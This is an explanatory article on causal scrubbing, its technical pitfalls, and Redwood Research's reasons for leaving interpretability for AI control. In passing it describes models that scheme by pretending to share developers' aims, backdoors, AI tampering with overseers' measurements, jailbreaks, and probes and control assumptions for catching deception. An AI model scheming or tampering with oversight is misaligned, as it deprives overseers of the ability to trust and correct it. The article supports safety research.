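Causal scrubbing permits a swap only if two inputs have exactly the same value in the interpretation, which is awkward for continuous features. If a component encodes a proportion, swapping 0.50 for 0.51 would be a sensible test, but the algorithm does not allow it. The team experimented with a version in which the hypothesis assigns probabilities to swaps, which would also let researchers search for hypotheses by gradient descent. They had not settled how to combine two such hypotheses.

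The dataset also limits the test. If a hypothesis concerns texts with one name at three particular positions and another name at three more, even a huge collection of web pages may contain only one such text, leaving nothing to swap in. Generating suitable texts would solve this. Correlated features are a harder problem. In the bracket experiments, the team's first version of claim 1 left out the check for an opening bracket at the start but still scored 88%, so the score gave little sign that anything was missing.

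Scrubbing can also improve a model's performance, which is a more troubling problem. Some components suppress a rule of thumb where it might not apply, as the negative name movers may do. On a dataset where the rule always works, these components only hurt performance. A hypothesis that leaves them out makes the rule look more effective than it is, which can hide the fact that the hypothesis also leaves out components that help.

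Random errors can also raise a hypothesis's score undeservedly. If two terms in a sum contain the same error with variance σ², the error in the sum has variance 4σ². Drawing the terms from separate inputs makes the errors independent, and the variance falls to 2σ². The team saw a similar effect in the bracket experiment. When they split the input to head 2.1 into parts and sampled them separately, one hypothesis's score rose from 77% to 84%, even though the hypothesis had become more specific and should have been harder to satisfy. They did not consider the improvement legitimate.

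They also constructed an extreme case in which a model has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, which it cannot compute. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, which averages 0.25 points. Suppose a researcher claims that the model computes the correct bit in hard rounds. Scrubbing then replaces half of the model's refusals with guesses from easy rounds, chosen to match the correct answer. The average rises to about 2.6, even though the explanation is false.

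In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on synthetic graphs where they knew the true algorithm. Causal scrubbing correctly identified true hypotheses and could measure how wrong a false one was. But some false hypotheses passed because scrubbing lowered the loss on some inputs and raised it on others, leaving the average unchanged. Comparing losses input by input would catch many of these cases, and Redwood's researchers had started doing this.

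Redwood proposed an adversary who adds detail to a hypothesis in whatever way changes the score most. The combined hypothesis allows a swap only if both the original and the adversary's version allow it. For the brackets, the adversary could require the parts to be sampled together, which would bring the 84% back to 77%. But the adversary is also allowed to redraw G, and two redrawn graphs may not fit together. Chan and colleagues call the freedom to redraw "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach". The Alignment Research Center had worked on essentially the same problem without solving it.

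Causal scrubbing can also require a lot of computation, because the algorithm visits a node once for every path from it to the output. In a graph with two nodes per layer and every possible connection between neighbouring layers, each extra layer doubles the number of paths, so ten layers give about a thousand paths and twenty give about a million. Redwood's researchers acknowledged that the amount of computation can grow exponentially and had tried several times to fix this.

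### Causal abstraction and automated circuit discovery

Atticus Geiger and his collaborators had developed a related approach, causal abstraction, which also compares a network with a simpler, human-readable model but intervenes on both. In the example with four inputs, a researcher could run the network on S and give A its activation from P. The same change in the simpler model turns the answer from False to True, so the network's answer should change too. Causal scrubbing tests only whether the network's behaviour stays the same after changes that should make no difference. It never makes this swap, because the simpler model gets different results for the first number in S and P.

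Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, classify causal scrubbing as a form of ablation because it uses the interpretation only to choose inputs and never intervenes on it. But causal scrubbing prescribes which swaps to make and how often, so it gives one score for a whole explanation. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, show that causal scrubbing and causal abstraction each accept some hypotheses that the other rejects, so neither is simply stricter.

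Automated circuit discovery (ACDC), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, can be used earlier, before the researcher has a hypothesis. Given a dataset and a measure of the behaviour, it searches the model for the connections that matter. It outputs a circuit without labels, so researchers still have to work out what the parts compute, and they can then test their answer with causal scrubbing. One of ACDC's developers said that causal scrubbing had inspired it. The same developer considered both methods slow, causal scrubbing because a graph has so many paths and ACDC because it has so many connections.

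Redwood's researchers also used scrubbing to search for circuits. They resampled each component in turn, kept those that mattered most, and repeated the process on whatever fed into them. Faster search methods have since appeared. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes the indirect object task, found that the best methods for locating circuits either estimate each component's contribution to the output or learn which parts of the model to keep.

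## Why Redwood stopped: Shlegeris's case and the replies to it

When Redwood published *Causal scrubbing* on 3 December 2022, the team expected the method to be a big part of its future interpretability work. That same month, as Shlegeris remembers it, he spent a week-long break in the REMIX programme wondering whether mechanistic interpretability made sense at all. He and Greenblatt had scored several explanations they had thought were good, and the scores were unimpressive. Greenblatt adds that the literature had seemed to them to show deeper understanding than it did, though he says they may have read it carelessly.

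Shlegeris's view has shifted more than once since then. In November 2022 he thought the explanations were seriously incomplete. A few months later, in a 2023 comment on *Causal scrubbing*, he was less sure, writing that he didn't really know what the scores meant. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. With the scores he had, he thought the explanations might be good enough for safety work or basically useless.

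In December 2023 Shlegeris and Greenblatt argued the sceptical side against Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Their written dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), ended without agreement. On 2 January 2024 Shlegeris reviewed causal scrubbing and called its negative results its core contribution. He still thought the metric was the most reasonable one available. But he wished Redwood had never researched interpretability, and he was glad the method had helped convince the team to stop. By 2025, when the podcast was recorded, he believed interpretability research might be worth doing after all, for different reasons from the ones Redwood started with.

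### Explanations that cover part of a behaviour

Shlegeris's argument starts with how little the explanations cover. In a May 2025 comment on Nanda's *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he wrote that he knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it tried to explain. Several of Redwood's published scores are higher than that.

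Greenblatt's unpublished study of "is" and "was" gave him a similar impression. He chose to study how models pick between the two words because that choice accounts for a relatively large part of their loss, not because it looked easy to explain. By his and Shlegeris's account, he took models with two to four layers and rewrote their computation as a sum, in which first-order terms give the effect of individual words on the prediction and higher-order terms adjust the total. He then read an enormous amount of web text to find out what each term was doing.

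He found one small heuristic after another. For example, the model paid more attention to a word if it was capitalised, and something else reduced that effect. Greenblatt made moderate progress, partly by switching to custom models built from polynomials, which are easier to break into terms. But he found no simple way to write the result down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

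Because the study was never published, nobody outside Redwood can check how much of the mess came from the models and how much from the method. Greenblatt doubts he was working at the right level of abstraction. Still, his choice of behaviour avoids a bias that affects much of the published work. If a researcher intervenes on a mechanism and the output changes as expected, the mechanism is part of the computation, but many others may each contribute a little.

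In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda's best counterexample was head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers in the indirect object circuit. Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing had found that it performs copy suppression, which means that when the model is about to predict a word that already appears in the text, the head makes that word less likely. Across the full range of training text, restricting the head to copy suppression preserved 77% of its effect on the loss. When they also limited its queries to the information they thought mattered, the figure dropped to 30–40%. Redwood's side replied that 30–40% is not a complete explanation, and that safety work might need "many nines of reliability".

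Nanda thought an explanation could be useful without being complete, since the gist of a mechanism, or one important part of it, may be enough. He also argued that models have understandable structure, though they could have turned out to have none. For example, heads that behave like induction heads appear in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and some neurons respond to French text. His opponents agreed that models have more structure than a random network, but they wanted a higher standard for explanations. They argued that a neuron that responds to French text may be doing something more specific that nobody has identified. They also guessed that replacing an induction head with code for strict induction would recover only 10–20% of the head's contribution.

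Nanda also objected to the measurement. Any ablation gives the model activations it would not normally have. Mean ablation changes the scale of the residual stream, resampling can bring in misleading information, and a head may have learned to cancel part of another head's output. So the test itself could have caused some of the missing performance. Redwood's side saw no reason to assume this when the explanation might be wrong.

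Nanda has a point about resampling. It can make a model do worse than it would with no information, so low scores may exaggerate what an explanation leaves out. Redwood's side was open, at least in theory, to retraining the rest of the model around an explanation, which might avoid this problem. Retraining would not help with "is" and "was", where Greenblatt had trouble even writing down an explanation.

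### The case for a 99% bar

Greenblatt roughly estimated that an explanation of a whole large model on ordinary text would have to cover 99% of the model. He placed explanations on a scale from a crude baseline, such as predicting words from their overall frequency, to the full performance of GPT-4. He estimated that an explanation scoring below 98% performs no better than GPT-3.5, but said he should double-check the estimate.

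The losses below are invented to match that estimate.

| Predictor | Loss | Score from word frequencies | Score from GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 7.0 | 0% | – |
| GPT-2 small | 3.0 | 80% | 0% |
| Explanation A | 2.5 | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1 | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |

Explanation A scores 90% but performs worse than GPT-3.5. It could leave out everything that GPT-4 can do and GPT-3.5 cannot, and a new danger is most likely to be among those abilities. Nanda asked whether it would be better to measure from GPT-2, as in the last column. That makes the percentages look less demanding, but his opponents pointed out that it only rescales the measure, since the explanation still has to reach the same loss.

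Nanda called the argument compelling but disputed its implications. He thinks most of the difference that matters for safety comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. If so, a researcher could explain those places without explaining 99% of the model. This is a good objection to 99% as a universal threshold, but it means researchers have to find the crucial places and explain them well. An average score of 50% doesn't show that they have. In reply, Redwood's side proposed testing this by picking a task that small models can't do and looking for a circuit that preserves 80% of a large model's advantage on it. Shlegeris and Greenblatt both expected this to fail. Nanda was not very optimistic either, though he thought multiple-choice questions might be a good place to try.

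Even full coverage might not rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while working against them. An explanation of a large model could be a huge program whose parts each make sense on their own but combine in ways nobody foresaw. The sceptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* doubted that evidence from interpretability would ever lower the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten, even if the field did well. Cutting the odds tenfold would lower a 20% probability to about 2.4%. They thought it could be much easier to show that a model is scheming than to show that it isn't, for example by using its internals to find inputs on which it misbehaves.

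A commenter on Nanda's 2025 post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run the explanation in place of the model and so leave out anything hidden in the other 0.1%. Shlegeris agreed in principle, but objected that existing explanations fall far short of 99.9%. According to another reply, a reconstruction can also carry information that nobody has understood, for instance in the exact values of its activations.

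### Can explanations get much better?

In his 2024 review, Shlegeris wrote that he did not expect interpretability research to produce very faithful explanations of anything but toy models. He has also suggested a reason, which he and Greenblatt discuss by comparison with biology. Proteins are a useful unit for understanding a cell because the parts of a protein are attached to each other, so they interact far more with each other than with anything else. Neural networks have no obvious equivalent, and any description at a higher level than the basic mathematical operations may lose a lot of detail. This is a conjecture, and Greenblatt says it doesn't mean there is no hope.

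One reply to the review listed cases where causal scrubbing had been useful. The commenter had used it to check earlier explanations of how small networks do modular arithmetic, and the explanations held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles, and Erik Jenner was pursuing a closely related research agenda. These examples show that the method can give a good explanation a good score. But the networks were toys or very small, so the examples don't contradict Shlegeris's claim about larger models.

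In the comments on *Causal scrubbing*, Shlegeris also gave three likely reasons why few people adopted the method: it is moderately annoying to implement, it makes researchers' explanations look bad, and the field puts little emphasis on checking whether explanations are faithful. The commenter who defended the method agreed that discouraging scores were part of the problem.

One hope for better explanations was the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. In the 2023 dialogue, Nanda thought that much of the apparent mess might come from superposition, in which features share dimensions. He thought good autoencoders might untangle these features, though he would have been surprised if they had reached the precision Greenblatt wanted. His opponents replied that this hope was coherent but needed its own argument,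 since the existing results did not support it.

Lucius Bushnaq raised a deeper problem in the comments on the dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues. In his example, a network draws animals using 50 internal variables, such as size and furriness. A sparse autoencoder trained on its activations might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because these are common combinations in the data. But the part of the network that draws uses only the variables for size, furriness and so on, so a researcher who studied the giraffe feature would learn little about how the network draws.

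Samuel Marks described an experiment that partly addresses this. He and two colleagues trained autoencoders on a small language model, then on the same model with randomised weights. If the features came only from patterns in the text, the randomised model should have produced good ones too. Instead, its most interesting features responded to single tokens, and most of the others had no obvious pattern. So autoencoders pick up something the model has learned, but the experiment doesn't show that their features are the variables the model computes with.

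Rohin Shah wrote in the same thread that, in practice, researchers don't recover 99% of the loss, even on pieces of behaviour, while keeping the explanation meaningfully sparse. By March 2025, enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders was waning, and Nanda (2025), in *White-box Methods for AI Control*, discussed recent findings that cast doubt on their practical value. Nanda placed himself between Anthropic, which he considered more committed to complete understanding, and sceptics such as Shlegeris.

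Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in late 2025 that the company's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now works directly on safety problems and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for those problems and give clear results. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda said the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

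So Nanda has come close to Shlegeris's view of what human researchers are likely to achieve. He makes an exception for future research done by large numbers of AI systems, because he doesn't feel able to predict what they would find.

### Whether simpler methods do as well

A partial explanation could still be useful if it did something that easier methods could not. In late 2022, Shlegeris and Greenblatt went through possible uses for a model's internals and often found an easier method that did not require a human-readable explanation. Redwood's projects in early 2023 had similar results. To detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, the team tried sophisticated methods related to causal scrubbing, but simple baselines did better. Simple methods also worked best on its benchmark for measurement tampering, where an AI interferes with the measurements its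 overseers rely on. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* had guessed that Redwood stopped because most things are better done without interpretability. Shlegeris and Greenblatt's account suggests that this was one of several reasons.

The same disagreement came up in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. Oliver Habryka, who moderated the dialogue, suggested asking a model an innocuous question and checking whether neurons associated with murder and deception became active. Redwood's side thought it would be more effective to train a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's activations) on examples of deception.

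But a probe depends on its training data. Suppose a developer trains one to detect whether a model believes a statement, and the true statements in the labelled data are also the ones that people believe. The probe may learn to detect popular opinion instead. Understanding how the model computes its own beliefs and how it computes popular opinion could help separate the two, as long as the relevant features are few and clear enough to recognise.

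Researchers have tried something similar on a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They used sparse autoencoder features to remove that reliance, without any data that separated gender from profession. Simply deleting tokens from the text later turned out to work well too. The task was therefore easier than it had seemed, and the result doesn't show whether interpretability would help on a harder one.

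Anthropic's auditing games are closer to the problem Redwood cared about, since investigators must find what is wrong with a model that someone has deliberately altered. Greenblatt notes that the successes so far came from noticing individual active features, without any detailed explanation. He thinks much weaker tools, which researchers could have built quickly, would plausibly have worked as well. Anthropic has also developed circuit tracing, which draws graphs of how features influence one another on a given prompt. The full graphs are enormous, so researchers prune them and sometimes adjust them by hand. The graphs are a promising source of hypotheses, but it is unclear whether they are better for this than methods that take less effort.

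The success of simple methods in these experiments may not carry over to commercial models. A commenter on Nanda's 2025 post pointed out that the altered models in such studies have had little training in how to present themselves, while companies put much more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly. Asking a commercial model about its goals may therefore be less informative than looking inside it. A reply noted that this is why research on AI control usually assumes that such questioning fails, and relies on limits to what the AI can do.

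Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more ambitious case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Developers can only discover jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, by trial and error. If they could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. Greater transparency could also make AI usable in finance and safety-critical work, where a few mistakes can do great harm. But blocking every jailbreak seems to require the near-complete coverage that Shlegeris and Nanda both doubt is achievable. Greenblatt worries that Anthropic will rely on interpretability in ways that its rate of progress doesn't justify.

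Nanda makes a more modest case for interpretability. He argues that it is inconsistent to reject behavioural tests as unreliable and then assume that interpretability will be reliable. He thinks neither is likely to give very high confidence about a superintelligent system, but their errors tend to differ, so using both should catch more problems. He also thinks interpretability would be worth funding even if it helped only with systems short of superintelligence, though he would probably try monitoring a model's written reasoning first.

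Shlegeris's conclusion in his 2024 review is compatible with much of this. He wanted anyone working with a model's internals to judge their methods on downstream tasks, meaning practical goals on which other methods can compete. A year earlier he had proposed using explanations to construct inputs that make a model fail, or to distinguish two mechanisms behind the same behaviour. Google DeepMind turned to proxy tasks for similar reasons. Good results on such tasks would support interpretability even if the explanations behind them scored badly.

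### What suited Redwood

Some of Shlegeris's regrets are specific to his organisation. He and Greenblatt are more inclined than many researchers to start from a future problem and work backwards to a project. They think Redwood should have spent those years forecasting how AI development might go and working out what a realistic safety plan would require. Shlegeris also envied work on "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave and then study. Greenblatt later led a successful project of this kind, which got most of its core results in about a month and a half of focused work.

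Temperament also mattered. Shlegeris says that Nanda takes a constructive approach, looking for papers that show something good happening. Shlegeris and Greenblatt had really hoped to explain "is" and "was", and were annoyed when they couldn't. They also dislike it when a field replaces its original goals with easier ones without saying so. None of this is a reason for an organisation with different strengths to avoid interpretability. Greenblatt calls Nanda's approach of picking good individual projects productive and reasonable.

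As Redwood's leaders lost confidence in interpretability, several staff left, some by choice and some because Shlegeris wanted them to leave. During 2023 Redwood moved to AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm even if they are trying to.

Both men would still like to see some interpretability projects. Greenblatt wants to know how language models make decisions when pursuing goals, and thinks researchers could study this without understanding every component, much as they can study how crows decide without knowing how each neuron works. Shlegeris would like a tool that trains a model on a single example and shows how its answers to other questions change. He now thinks that if Redwood was going to do interpretability at all, it should have worked more like biologists with the first microscope, who could look at whatever was interesting and report what they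 saw.
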